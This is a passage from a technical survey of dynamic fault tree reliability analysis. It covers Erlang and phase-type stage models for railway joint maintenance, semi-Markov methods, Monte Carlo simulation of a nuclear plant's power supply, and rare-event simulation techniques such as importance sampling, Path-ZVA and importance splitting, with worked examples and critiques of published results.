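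Failure records may not show this effect. In the model of Ruijters and colleagues, a joint's expected number of failures per year is almost constant after the first two years, because maintenance keeps renewing the worn parts. A constant rate would fit such records well, but it wouldn't show what happens if inspections become less frequent. Guck and colleagues note that failure rates in railway fault trees depend on the amount and quality of preventive maintenance, and these are usually unknown for recorded failures.

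### Building a lifetime from stages

A lifetime that consists of k exponential stages in a row, all with the same rate, has an Erlang distribution. For a mean lifetime of m, each stage has rate k/m. The probability of failure by time t is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−kt/m) Σ (kt/m)^i / i!, with i running from 0 to k − 1.

Each stage has a mean of m/k and a variance of (m/k)². The variances add up to m²/k, so the standard deviation is m/√k, which is 1/√k of the mean. Using more stages therefore makes the failure time more predictable without changing its mean.

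| Stages | Spread relative to the mean | Fails before half the mean | Lasts more than 1.5 times the mean | Joint states of ten components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 39% | 22% | 1,024 |
| 3 | 58% | 19% | 17% | 1,048,576 |
| 4 | 50% | 14% | 15% | 9,765,625 |
| 10 | 32% | 3% | 7% | about 26 billion |

Phase-type distributions generalize the Erlang distribution by allowing the stages to have different rates and the path through them to branch. A branch at the start could represent a batch in which a few units have a defect and fail early. Unlike an Erlang distribution, a phase-type distribution can describe such a batch even if the spread of its failure times is larger than their mean. Guck and colleagues point out that phase-type distributions can approximate any failure-time distribution to a given precision.

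Since every stage is exponential, the model is still a Markov chain, and the solvers from the earlier sections still work. But the number of states grows quickly, as the last column of the table shows. A component with k stages has k + 1 states, including failure, so ten independent components have (k + 1)¹⁰ states. If the ten are identical and only the number in each state matters, a model with four stages per component needs just 1,001 states. The parts of a real system are rarely identical. The stages that Ruijters and colleagues list for the railway joint have two billion combinations, although no single joint is exposed to every failure mode. They used simulation, which can handle any failure-time distribution without building these states.

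### Where the numbers came from

ProRail supplied a table of failure modes with their effects and frequencies. Ruijters and colleagues also used a questionnaire to ask maintenance experts at several contractors how long each failure takes to develop without maintenance, how often it occurs in less than half that time, and which of five curves best describes the loss of condition. The chosen curve determined the number of stages of wear. The experts' answers mostly agreed. Experts also had to translate physical limits, such as a vertical deformation of 5 mm, into these stages.

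Ruijters and colleagues then adjusted some parameters until the predicted failures matched ProRail's incident database. The table compares predicted and recorded failures per year among 50,000 joints. A fishplate is a metal plate bolted to the side of the rails to hold them together.

| Failure mode | Stages | Predicted | Recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor geometry | 4 | 110 | 48 |
| Broken fishplate | 4 | 129 | 83 |
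| Rail head broken out | 4 | 68 | 30 |
| Glue connection broken | 4 | 70 | 37 |
| Overhang | 4 | 212 | 200 |
| Short circuit from shavings | 4 | 156 | 150 |
| Short circuit from splinters | 1 | 254 | 261 |
| Short circuit from a foreign object | 1 | 199 | 200 |
| All fourteen listed modes | | 1,252 | 1,057 |

The total is 18 per cent too high, and the first four rows account for nearly all of the excess. For poor geometry, Ruijters and colleagues suspect that engineers often report the immediate defect rather than the underlying cause. For the other three, they say workers often repair mechanical damage before it reaches the official threshold.

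The close agreement in the other rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was tuned to the same database. In the model, for example, a foreign object causes a failure once in 250 years per joint, which gives 200 failures a year among 50,000 joints, exactly the recorded number. The number of replacements is a better test, because the model was tuned to match failures. The model predicts about 3,680 replacements a year, while ProRail's records show about 3,000. Ruijters and colleagues think the model predicts more because workers sometimes make a minor repair where the model replaces the whole joint.

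### What the study found about maintenance

The reference policy has four inspections a year. Ruijters and colleagues compared it with several alternatives, using 40,000 simulated runs for each result. Costs include the social cost of closing the track.

| Policy | Total cost | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 1 | 1 |
| Replace the joint whenever it needs a repair | 1.65 | 0.76 |
| Lower the repair threshold by a third | 1.16 | 0.48 |
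| Also replace every joint after 5 years | 1.85 | 0.88 |
| Also replace every joint after 20 years | 1.17 | 0.97 |

Replacing every joint after five years prevents only 12 per cent of failures, because inspections already catch most of the gradual wear and a new joint is as vulnerable to splinters and foreign objects as an old one. Repairing joints earlier would halve failures and cost 16 per cent more, but Ruijters and colleagues doubt that all kinds of wear are visible early enough.

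The researchers conclude that the reference policy is close to cost-optimal. Cost varies very little between two and six inspections a year, and the difference is within the simulation's margin of error. If joints failed half as often, two inspections a year would be best, and if they failed twice as often, six to eight would be. Even then, choosing the best frequency would save at most 12 per cent compared with four inspections. These results apply to the present joint design. *Fault Maintenance Trees*, an account of the same project, reports that a new design offers significant savings.

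### Why fixed inspection dates fit badly

The interval between inspections is fixed at three months, and an Erlang distribution can match a fixed interval exactly only with infinitely many stages. A spread of 5 per cent takes 400 stages, and a spread of 1 per cent takes 10,000. Because the inspection timer runs alongside everything else in the model, a timer with k stages makes the Markov chain about k times as large.

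Cauchi, Hoque and colleagues had to accept this compromise for a heating and ventilation system in *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking of Smart Building Maintenance using Fault Maintenance Trees* (2018). They used three stages each for the weekly inspections, the half-yearly cleaning and the complete overhaul every 20 years. With three stages, an overhaul planned for year 20 happens before year 10 in 19 per cent of cases and after year 30 in 17 per cent.

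In the overhang example, replacing the exact three-month inspection interval with such a timer, using three stages, doubles the expected number of failures from 0.0023 to 0.0046 per year. This happens because the timer occasionally leaves a long gap between inspections, which gives a joint time to pass through several stages of wear unnoticed.

To keep their chains manageable, Cauchi and colleagues also solved part of a tree separately and replaced it with a single component. This reduced one chain from 193,543 states to 63,937 and changed the probability of surviving 15 years from 0.3290 to 0.3270. Both chains use Erlang timers, so comparing them does not measure the error that the timers cause.

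### Semi-Markov models

A semi-Markov model can use the actual lifetime distributions without dividing them into stages. It jumps between states like a Markov chain, but the time it spends in a state can have any distribution. The next jump may depend on how long the process has been in its present state, but not on anything that happened before it entered that state.

Write Q_ik(t) for the probability that the process, having just entered state i, jumps to state k within time t, and G_i(t) for the probability that it leaves i at all within that time. The probability p_ij(t) of being in state j a time t after entering i is then

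p_ij(t) = δ_ij (1 − G_i(t)) + Σ_k ∫₀ᵗ p_kj(t − x) dQ_ik(x),

where δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same state and 0 otherwise. The first term covers the case in which the process never leaves i. The second covers a first jump to k at time x, which leaves t − x for the rest. A Laplace–Stieltjes transform turns the integrals into products, so a program can solve the equations by ordinary matrix algebra and then transform the result back.

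The term p_kj(t − x) is also the method's weak point, because it treats the process as starting afresh in state k. That is correct for a cold spare, which is new when the primary fails, but wrong for two worn components that have been running side by side. If each lasts exactly five years and the system works until both have failed, the system should fail after five years. A semi-Markov model whose states record only which components have failed would treat the second component as new when the first failed, so the system would last ten years. With the four-stage lifetimes of the overhang example, the true mean is 6.4 years and this model would give 8.6. Avoiding the error requires a state that includes the age of every running component, which the stages of a phase-type distribution represent approximately.

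Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi (2020), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Dynamic Fault Trees Solution through Semi-Markov Process*, keep the models small by solving one gate at a time. They model each gate as a semi-Markov process with at most five states and use the resulting failure-time distribution as an input to the gate above. The computation therefore grows with the number of gates instead of exponentially with the number of components. However, the method is only approximate for trees in which a component appears more than once. For priority-AND gates, they claim an exact result only if the right-hand input is a simple component.

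| Tree | Time | Semi-Markov method | Other methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten components with one priority-AND gate | 1,000 hours | 0.363 | 0.363 (earlier published result) |
| Cardiac assist system, with lower failure rates than before | 100,000 hours | 0.3635 | 0.3650 (Bayesian network) |
| Aircraft fuel system | 500 hours | 0.590 | 0.556 (Petri net), 0.529 (Bayesian network) |
| Nine components, one of them repeated | 100 hours | 0.451 | 0.493 (Galileo), 0.600 (simulation), 0.600 (Yuge and Yanagi) |

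For the last tree, Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi take Galileo's value as the reference and conclude that their method is the most accurate of the other three methods. But simulation and Yuge and Yanagi's method agree to within 0.0002 at every time in the comparison. If those two are right, their semi-Markov result is 25 per cent too low, rather than the 8 per cent implied by Galileo's value.

All four comparisons use constant failure rates, so they test the gate-by-gate solution but not how the method handles wear. In a further example, the method matched an algebraic solution when three of the ten components in the first tree had Weibull distributions, a common choice when the failure rate changes with age. Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi acknowledge that semi-Markov processes have difficulty with several non-exponential events running at once. They suggest using phase-type approximations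 instead, or Markov regenerative processes, in which the future depends only on the current state at certain jumps but can depend on earlier history at other times.

In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Stochastic Fault Trees for Proactive Maintenance of Railway Vehicles*, Carnevali, Fantechi and colleagues (2026) use semi-Markov processes with parallel regions, which let several processes run at once. They fit lifetime distributions to diagnostic alarms and repair records from the traction control units of older Italian trains, and argue that an exponential distribution matches only the mean of such data. Their fault trees have only static gates, so the method doesn't cover spares or priority-AND gates. Its accuracy also depends on repair records that drivers and maintenance staff usually fill in by hand.

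## The nuclear plant power supply: simulating failures

A nuclear plant needs electricity even after its reactor has shut down, because pumps have to keep cooling the fuel. The power normally comes from the grid, and on-site diesel generators take over when the grid fails. If the generators fail too, the plant has a station blackout.

In a dynamic fault tree, the generators are spares that staff test at fixed intervals, take out of service for maintenance and repair when they break. Durga Rao, Gopika and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic fault tree analysis using Monte Carlo simulation in probabilistic safety assessment*, argue that Markov chains suit such a system badly because the chain is large, times must be exponentially distributed, and tests and maintenance of spares are very hard to include. They used Monte Carlo simulation instead, which generates many random histories of the system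 and counts how many end in failure.

The simulation method was first tested on a published problem with non-repairable components, and its reported results agreed well with the published ones. It was then applied to a simplified power supply for a nuclear plant, with repairs and with spares that undergo tests and maintenance. The reported results again agreed well, this time with an analytical calculation. Finally, the method was applied to a plant's reactor regulation system to demonstrate it on a large problem. Besides single estimates, the simulation produced distributions of failure times and repair times.

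### One random history

Nothing changes in a fault tree between one failure or repair and the next, so a simulator can jump from event to event. This is discrete-event simulation, and one run works as follows:

1. Start at time zero with every component working. Draw a random failure time for each component that can fail, and put these times on a list.
2. Move the clock to the earliest event on the list.
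3. Change the status of that component, then update the gates above it and switch spares on or off.
4. Draw times for events that have become possible, such as the repair of a failed component, and delete events that no longer are.
5. Record whether the top event has occurred. Repeat from step 2 until the mission ends, or until the first system failure if the analyst only wants the unreliability.

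To draw a failure time, the program takes a random number U between 0 and 1 and finds the time at which the component's probability of having survived is U. For a constant failure rate λ, this time is −ln(U)/λ. Other distributions only need a different formula.

Take a spare gate with the grid as its primary and one diesel generator as a cold spare. The grid fails once in 1,000 hours on average and takes 10 hours to restore. The diesel fails once in 100 running hours and takes 50 hours to repair. All these times are exponential, and the rates are illustrative. One run over 1,000 hours might go like this:

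| Time (hours) | Event | Grid | Diesel | New times drawn, with U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | start | working | standby | grid fails at 356.7 (0.70) |
| 356.7 | grid fails | in repair | running | grid back at 363.6 (0.50), diesel fails at 379.0 (0.80) |
| 363.6 | grid back | working | standby | grid fails at 794.4 (0.65) |
| 794.4 | grid fails | in repair | running | grid back at 810.5 (0.20), diesel fails at 804.9 (0.90) |
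| 804.9 | diesel fails | in repair | in repair | diesel back at 830.5 (0.60) |
| 810.5 | grid back | working | in repair | grid fails at 2,014.5 (0.30) |
| 830.5 | diesel back | working | standby | none |

The diesel does not fail during the first outage. In the second it fails after 10.5 hours, and the spare gate fails with it. The blackout lasts 5.6 hours, until the grid returns. This run therefore counts as a failure in the unreliability estimate and contributes a downtime of 0.56 per cent to the estimate of unavailability, the share of time that the system is down.

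At 363.6 hours the program deletes the diesel's planned failure at 379.0, because the diesel has stopped. The program can draw a new failure time at the next start only because the exponential distribution is memoryless. If the diesel wore out with use, the program would have to store the 6.9 hours already run.

This system is small enough to solve exactly. The probability of at least one blackout in 1,000 hours is 0.0855. Without repairs it would be 0.591.

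### Tests and failed starts

Simulating real generators requires a few more kinds of event. *Simulation based reliability evaluation of AC power supply system* (Durga Rao, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2007), an earlier study of an Indian nuclear plant, included the plant's test and maintenance policies for diesel generators and circuit breakers. It also treated starting a generator separately from running it until the end of its mission. A simulator can handle a failed start by drawing one extra random number between 0 and 1. If a diesel fails to start 2 per cent of the time, it stays off whenever that number is below 0.02.

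Tests matter because a waiting diesel can break without anyone noticing. Suppose this happens at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and staff test the diesel every 720 hours, about once a month. If we ignore the time for testing and repair, the diesel is unavailable 3.5 per cent of the time. A Markov chain that replaces the fixed interval with an exponential one of the same mean gives 6.7 per cent. The railway joint's inspections caused the same difficulty. In a simulation, the tests are events at 720 hours, 1,440 hours and so on.

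### How many runs are enough

If k of N independent runs end in failure, the estimate of the unreliability p is p̂ = k/N. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/N), so the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N).

With 10,000 runs of the grid and diesel, the interval would extend about 0.0055 on either side of the estimate, or 6.4 per cent of the true value. Halving this margin requires four times as many runs, and each further correct digit requires a hundred times as many.

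For a half-width of 10 per cent of p, we set 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/N) equal to 0.1p and solve for N:

N = 1.96² (1 − p) / (0.1² p) ≈ 384 (1 − p)/p.

Simulating the grid and diesel takes about 4,100 runs. In general, estimating the probability of a rare event takes about 384 observed failures, however many runs that requires. An analyst who doesn't know p in advance can use this rule with a short pilot simulation to work out roughly how many runs to plan for.

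*Transient Evaluation of Non-Markovian Models by Stochastic State Classes and Simulation* (2024) includes a repairable dynamic fault tree of a backup power supply. Simulating it 50,000 times took 44.7 seconds, or about 1,100 runs a second. The table assumes this speed for every system.

| Probability of failure | Runs for ±10 per cent | Time at 1,100 runs a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3,457 | 3 seconds |
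| 0.01 | 38,032 | 35 seconds |
| 0.001 | 383,776 | 6 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 384 million | 4 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 384 billion | 11 years |

Katoen and Stoelinga suggest 10,000 samples as an example for a probability of 0.001. That would produce only about ten failures and a half-width of 62 per cent, which is only enough to show the order of magnitude. *Rare-Event Estimation for Dynamic Fault Trees* (2016) calls direct simulation of rare events impossible because it needs at least 10⁹ to 10¹¹ runs. By the formula above, these run counts correspond to probabilities of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻⁹. On today's computers, 10⁹ runs are slow but feasible. Beyond that, an analyst needs a method that makes failures more frequent and corrects the estimate, such as the one in *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019).

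The interval formula is unreliable when failures are few. With no failures, it gives an interval of zero width around zero, which wrongly implies that failure is impossible. N runs without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 3/N, because a larger p would produce at least one failure in at least 95 per cent of such experiments. Ten thousand runs without a failure therefore show only that p is below about 0.0003.

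Sometimes far fewer runs are enough. If the blackout probability only has to be below 0.2, and 9 of the first 100 runs end in a blackout, the interval is 0.03 to 0.15, so the system meets the requirement.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking applies the same sampling to properties that the analyst states formally, such as "the top event occurs within 1,000 hours". The program checks the property on each run and estimates the probability that it holds. Katoen and Stoelinga describe it as a modern form of discrete-event simulation.

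The simulator uses very little memory because it never builds the state space. For the largest vehicle guidance tree, it would store the status and next event of 114 components, whereas the Markov chain has more than five million states. The runs are also independent, so an analyst can divide them among many processors. At the speed in the table, a hundred processors would finish 384 million runs in about an hour.

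A simulation can use almost any combination of distributions, as in the railway joint study. Katoen and Stoelinga also mention a study of the compressor that supplies air to a train's doors and brakes. It found that the compressor's scheduled overhaul may not always be worth the cost.

In exchange, the analyst gives up certainty, because about one in twenty 95 per cent intervals misses the true value, whereas the bounds from a partial Markov chain always contain it. Katoen and Stoelinga doubt that this is a real disadvantage, since the failure rates are often estimates themselves. Their argument is fair for a single system whose rates are known only to within a factor of two, but it is less convincing when an engineer compares two similar designs. An error in a shared failure rate affects both designs in much the same way, while random noise can hide a small difference between them, as it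 may have done with the railway joint's inspection frequencies.

Nondeterminism is a more basic problem. If two spare gates need the same spare at the same instant and the tree doesn't specify which gets it, a simulator has to choose in order to continue. Whether it chooses at random or always favours the left-hand gate, the estimate relies on a rule that isn't in the tree. More runs narrow the confidence interval but don't show how much the estimate depends on that rule.

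### Simulating cut sequences

Most simulators work through all the gates at every event. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A numerical simulation method for a repairable dynamic fault tree*, argue that this wastes time on redundant logic. They first derive the tree's minimal cut sequences. In each run, the program then draws alternating working and repair times for every component and looks for periods in which all the components of a sequence are down, having failed in the right order. If periods from different sequences overlap, the program merges them to avoid counting the same downtime twice.

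The grid and diesel have one cut sequence, ⟨grid, diesel⟩. In the run above, the grid was down from 794.4 to 810.5 hours and the diesel from 804.9 to 830.5. The system failure starts with the later of the two failures and ends with the earlier of the two repairs, so it lasts from 804.9 to 810.5 hours, as before.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on an adapted cardiac assist system with nine components. Each component fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour and takes two hours to repair on average. With 10,000 runs for each of six mission times from 100 to 1,000 hours, the simulated unavailability ranged from 0.003943 to 0.004054. The Markov solution was 0.003999 at every mission time, so the largest difference was 1.4 per cent.

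This agreement barely tests the dynamic gates. Two of the nine components can each stop the device alone by failing. Each is down for 0.001/0.501, or 0.2 per cent, of the time, and together they account for an unavailability of 0.003988, nearly the whole result. Order and standby matter only in the pump unit, which fails when all three pumps are down. The expected number of such failures in 10,000 runs of 1,000 hours is about 0.08, so the simulation probably never produced one, and an error in the pump logic would not have shown up.

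The claim about speed is also weak. The simulation took three to four seconds, while Xu and colleagues estimate that building the Markov chain by hand, with its 272 states and 758 transitions, would take about 3.5 hours. But nobody needs to build it by hand, and a program such as Storm can easily handle a chain of that size.

The method's main advantage is that it allows repairs and non-exponential lifetimes together. According to Xu and colleagues, two earlier simulators for dynamic fault trees, DFTSim and MatCarloRE, didn't allow repairs. In a second experiment, they gave three components lognormal lifetimes, and the unavailability rose from 0.0025 at 50 hours to 0.0326 at 300 hours. They had no Markov result to compare these values with, although a phase-type approximation could have provided one.

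They also counted how often each component's failure was the one that brought the system down, a measure of importance that takes almost no extra work in a simulation. The two components without a backup ranked highest, as expected. The method can't yet handle failures on demand, whose probability doesn't depend on time. This would be a serious limitation for a nuclear power supply, because a diesel generator that doesn't start is a failure on demand.

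The benchmark in *Emergency Power Supply* (Bouissou, 2017) would be a harder test. It is a real nuclear plant's power supply, with many redundancies, reconfigurations and repairs. Bouissou models it in a related formalism that combines Boolean logic with Markov processes, and gives partial results for its reliability and availability.

### Calculating the first events and simulating the rest

One can also combine simulation with exact calculation. In the backup supply from *Transient Evaluation of Non-Markovian Models by Stochastic State Classes and Simulation*, a battery bridges interruptions of the AC supply, and staff replace it periodically. If the AC supply fails during a replacement, an emergency mechanism starts two diesel generators. The generators are a cold spare for the subsystem of battery and AC supply, so they can't fail while that subsystem works. Repairing the subsystem resets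 the generators.

The mixed method analytically calculates the possible sequences of events up to a chosen depth and the distributions of the remaining times, then simulates only what follows. Unlikely early sequences therefore get their own simulated continuations, whereas simulation alone would include them only if they occurred by chance. With a depth of five and 10,000 continuations for each branch, the calculation took 7.8 seconds, and with a depth of twelve it took 41.0 seconds. The paper reports higher accuracy than with simulation alone, which had taken 44.7 seconds. But the number of event sequences can grow rapidly with depth, so in a large tree the analytical part may have to stop at a shallow depth.

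## Railway relay cabinets: simulating very rare failures

A relay cabinet beside a railway line houses the relays that control signals and points. Railways duplicate this equipment and repair it quickly, so a complete failure can be too rare for ordinary simulation, which needs about 384 observed failures for an accuracy of 10 per cent. Katoen and Stoelinga name two techniques that need far fewer runs, and researchers have applied both to dynamic fault trees. Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the model to make failures common, then corrects the estimate for this change. Importance splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and copies the runs that come close to failure.

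### Two cabinets

The example tree in *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* has an AND gate above a relay cabinet with a spare. A smaller example has one relay cabinet and one high-voltage cabinet, with no spare, and the installation fails when both are down. The relay cabinet fails once in 10,000 hours on average, and the high-voltage cabinet once in 100 million hours. Repairing either one takes ten hours on average. These rates are illustrative, and all failure and repair times are exponentially distributed.

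A simulator can divide the history of this system into cycles. Each cycle starts with both cabinets working and has only two steps. First, one cabinet fails. Then either the other fails too and the system fails, or a repair finishes first and both cabinets work again.

| Order of failures | Probability of this first failure | Probability that the second failure precedes the repair | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
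| Relay, then high-voltage | 0.9999 | 0.0000001 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| High-voltage, then relay | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

The system therefore fails in a given cycle with probability 2.0 × 10⁻⁷. The two orders contribute equally, even though the high-voltage cabinet hardly ever fails first. A cycle lasts about 10,010 hours, so the mean time to failure is about 50 billion hours. Each system failure lasts five hours on average, which gives an unavailability of about 10⁻¹⁰. Ordinary simulation would need 48 billion cycles to estimate the per-cycle failure probability to within 2 per cent.

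### Weighting the runs

Suppose the simulator instead tosses a fair coin at each step, first to choose which cabinet fails and then to choose between a second failure and a repair. Half of all runs now end in failure. To correct for this, the program gives each failing run a weight, called its likelihood ratio. If a run passes through steps with true probabilities p₁, p₂, … and the simulator used q₁, q₂, …, the weight is

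L = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × …

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by the total number of runs. For the order "relay, then high-voltage", the weight is (0.9999/0.5) × (10⁻⁷/0.5), or 4.0 × 10⁻⁷. The other order has almost the same weight. Since half the runs fail, the average is 2.0 × 10⁻⁷, which is the correct value. With 10,000 runs, the 95 per cent interval is ±2 per cent.

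The estimate is unbiased for any choice of q that keeps every path to failure possible. A path with true probability P and simulated probability Q appears in a fraction Q of the runs on average and has weight P/Q, so its average contribution to the estimate is P.

### A narrow interval around the wrong value

An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in almost every experiment. Suppose the analyst uses the coin only for the second step and leaves the first at its true probabilities, because the first step always produces a failure anyway. The high-voltage cabinet then fails first in only one run in 10,000, and half of those runs end in a repair. With 10,000 runs, there is a 61 per cent chance that the second row of the table never appears among the failures.

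In that case the program reports about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value, with an interval of ±2 per cent. Nothing in the output suggests a problem. If one such run appears, its weight of 0.002 is 10,000 times that of the others. The estimate then jumps to 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ and the interval widens to ±130 per cent. The average over many repetitions is correct, but most repetitions give an estimate that is too low.

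Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2018), in *Path-ZVA*, report a real case of this. Their system has five components of type 1 and two of type 2, and it fails when all the components of either type are down. Repair of type 1 components starts only after two of them have failed. After a single type 1 failure, the system therefore loops about fifty times through the failure and repair of a type 2 component. On each loop there is a small chance that the second type 2 component fails before the first is repaired.

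They tried several methods with 10,000 runs each. The true probability is 1.96 × 10⁻⁷.

| Method | Estimate | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary simulation | no failures | none |
| Balanced failure biasing | 1.14 × 10⁻⁷ | ±7% |
| A version adapted to loops | 1.92 × 10⁻⁷ | ±24% |
| Path-ZVA, distances only | 2.02 × 10⁻⁷ | ±7% |
| Path-ZVA, path probabilities | 1.96 × 10⁻⁷ | ±0.00% |

Balanced failure biasing, an older method, gives failures a combined probability of one half whenever a repair is possible and divides this equally among them. Here its interval excludes the true value by a wide margin. The simulator completes another round of the loop with probability 1/4, compared with 0.98 in the real system, so the sample contains almost no long stays in the loop, although these account for nearly half of the failure probability.

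The variance of this estimate is infinite. Each extra round multiplies a path's contribution to the average squared weight by 0.98²/0.25, or 3.8, so the sum over all numbers of rounds diverges. The reported ±7 per cent reflects only the paths that were sampled. Reijsbergen warns in his thesis that an unsuitable change of probabilities can have this effect.

### How Path-ZVA chooses the probabilities

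In theory there is a perfect choice. Write π(z) for the probability that the system fails before the end of the cycle if it is now in state z. If the simulator moves from x to z with probability

q(x, z) = p(x, z) π(z) / Σ_y p(x, y) π(y),

every run ends in failure and has the same weight, which is the answer. For the two cabinets, this rule lets each fail first in half the runs and never allows a repair. A single run would give 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ exactly. Of course, anyone who knew π for every state would not need to simulate.

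Path-ZVA, where ZVA stands for zero-variance approximation, replaces π with an estimate based on the shortest paths to failure. Length here measures improbability rather than the number of steps. The analyst chooses a small number ε, and each transition gets a length equal to the power of ε that roughly matches its probability. Repairs typically have length 0 and failures length 1, with higher values for exceptionally rare failures. The program then works as follows:

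1. Explore the chain from the starting state, always taking the nearest unexplored state next. Stop after covering all the states that are no farther from the start than system failure is.
2. If a loop consists only of likely steps, replace it with direct transitions that have the same overall probabilities.
3. Work backwards from failure to find each explored state's distance to it, and add up the probabilities of the shortest paths. For this step, treat the states just outside the explored region as if they led straight to failure.
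4. Simulate with the new probabilities inside the region. If a run leaves the region, continue with the original ones.

The simpler version of the method estimates π as ε to the power of the distance, and the other uses the summed probability of the shortest paths. With ε = 0.001, the two cabinets can fail in either order, and both paths have length 2. In the simpler version, the high-voltage cabinet fails first in 9 per cent of runs, and 10,000 runs give an interval of ±2.8 per cent. The other version is exact here because the two shortest paths are the only paths.

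Exploring only the nearby states makes the method practical for very large chains, as three models from Reijsbergen and colleagues show:

| Model | States in the whole chain | States explored | States on the border |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distributed database | 421,875 | 48 | 84 |
| Fault-tolerant database | 14,762,250,000 | 87 | 1,060 |
| Fault-tolerant control system | 1,855,425,871,872 | 116 | 2,928 |

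Reijsbergen and colleagues prove that, as failures become rarer, the relative error of the simpler version stays bounded and that of the other version shrinks to zero. In one experiment, a system has two types of component, each with one active unit and three spares, and fails when all four units of either type are down. The table gives the half-width of the interval for 10,000 runs.

| Probability of failure | Balanced failure biasing | Path-ZVA, distances only | Path-ZVA, path probabilities |
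| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 1.00% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.46% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.55% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.54% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

They list only the first row for ordinary simulation, with an interval of ±6.08 per cent. That interval must come from about a million runs, since 10,000 runs would give ±62 per cent.

The program can narrow the interval further with little extra calculation. It has already computed the total probability of the shortest paths, so it can add this number directly and use the simulation only for the remaining paths.

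### DFTRES and the cabinet model

Ruijters, Reijsbergen and colleagues extended this method to dynamic fault trees with repairs in *Rare event simulation for dynamic fault trees* (2019). In the first version of the study, two years earlier, they combined it with DFTCalc's compositional construction of the state space. They tested it on three families of trees, some of which neither exact methods nor ordinary simulation could handle.

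At first, according to *Zen and the art of railway maintenance* (Ruijters, 2018), the method could calculate only long-run average availability, but was much faster than ordinary simulation for systems that are rarely down. It was limited to averages because Path-ZVA estimates the probability of failure per cycle and does not account for how long a cycle takes. Unreliability over a short mission is also hard to estimate, because 99.9 per cent of ten-hour runs of the two cabinets would end before anything failed. A technique called forcing samples the time of the first failure from within the ten hours and multiplies the run's weight by 0.001, the probability of a failure in that time.

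DFTRES, the rare-event simulator of Budde and colleagues, includes both techniques. It uses DFTCalc to translate a tree into small automata, then simplifies them. By default, it joins two automata only if the result has at most 256 states, so it never has to build the complete chain. It can model components that wear out in stages and are inspected periodically. It can also estimate the mean time to failure, but only by ordinary simulation.

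Budde and colleagues tested DFTRES on four trees: a model of railway cabinets, repairable versions of the parallel processor and NASA's example computer, and a tree called RBC. They estimated the unreliability for seven mission times between 0.001 and 1, with a target of 5 per cent relative error. Each calculation took seconds on a desktop processor with eight threads. The run time depended mainly on the structure of the tree and the length of its shortest paths to failure, and hardly at all on how small the probability was. They say the program can handle probabilities below 10⁻³⁰.

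For unavailability, Budde and colleagues ran the program for between half a minute and ten minutes. The confidence intervals had relative widths of about 0.001 per cent, and these widths shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the running time. In these experiments they measured speed and interval width but did not compare the estimates with exact values. That comparison matters because, as they warn, a nominal 95 per cent interval may contain the true value considerably less than 95 per cent of the time when probabilities are so extreme.

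### Copying promising runs

Path-ZVA needs a Markov chain, so it can't directly handle a repair that takes exactly eight hours. Importance splitting can handle it because it leaves all the distributions unchanged.

The method needs an importance function, which gives each state a score for how close it is to system failure. Thresholds divide the scores into levels. When a run reaches a new level, the program saves the run's state and starts several copies from there.

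Suppose a system fails when it reaches the third of three levels, and a run has probability 0.01 of reaching each level from the one before, so the failure probability is 10⁻⁶. Out of 1,000 runs, about ten reach the first level. The program makes 100 copies of each, and about ten of these copies reach the second level. Copying those in the same way produces about ten failures. Multiplying the fractions of runs that succeed at each stage, each about 0.01, gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁶. Ordinary simulation would need about ten million runs to observe ten failures.

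Ten failures are still too few for an accurate result. An interval of ±10 per cent requires about 114,000 runs per level, or 342,000 in total, compared with 384 million for ordinary simulation. The lower figure assumes that all the states in which runs enter a level have the same chance of reaching the next. Copies are also useful only if they can develop differently. A copy that inherits every failure time already drawn repeats the original run until the program draws a new one.

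Splitting usually relies on an expert to supply the importance function. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* describes how to derive it automatically from the structure of the tree. An AND gate comes closer to failure with each input that fails, so its score can be the sum of its inputs' scores. An OR gate fails as soon as one input does, so it can take the highest of its inputs' scores. The scores need scaling so that one failure out of two counts for more than one out of ten.

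Budde and Stoelinga, in *Automated Rare Event Simulation for Fault Tree Analysis via Minimal Cut Sets*, start from the cut sets instead. Suppose a tree has the cut sets {high-voltage cabinet, relay cabinet, spare relay cabinet} and {power supply, battery}. If the high-voltage cabinet, relay cabinet and power supply have failed, the first set is two-thirds complete and the second is half complete. One can then score the state by its most complete set, which gives two-thirds. A priority-AND gate needs an additional rule, because the components in a nearly complete set may have failed in an order that can no longer cause a failure.

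In experiments by Budde and his co-authors, splitting gave narrower intervals than ordinary simulation on the most resilient trees. The journal article *Analysis of non-Markovian repairable fault trees through rare event simulation* (Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2022) continues this work. Budde's program FIG, the Finite Improbability Generator, implements splitting. According to the DFTRES paper, FIG's method is less suited to dynamic fault trees than importance sampling. Budde is an author of both programs, which gives this claim some weight, but the paper includes no experiment comparing them.

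### Where the techniques break down

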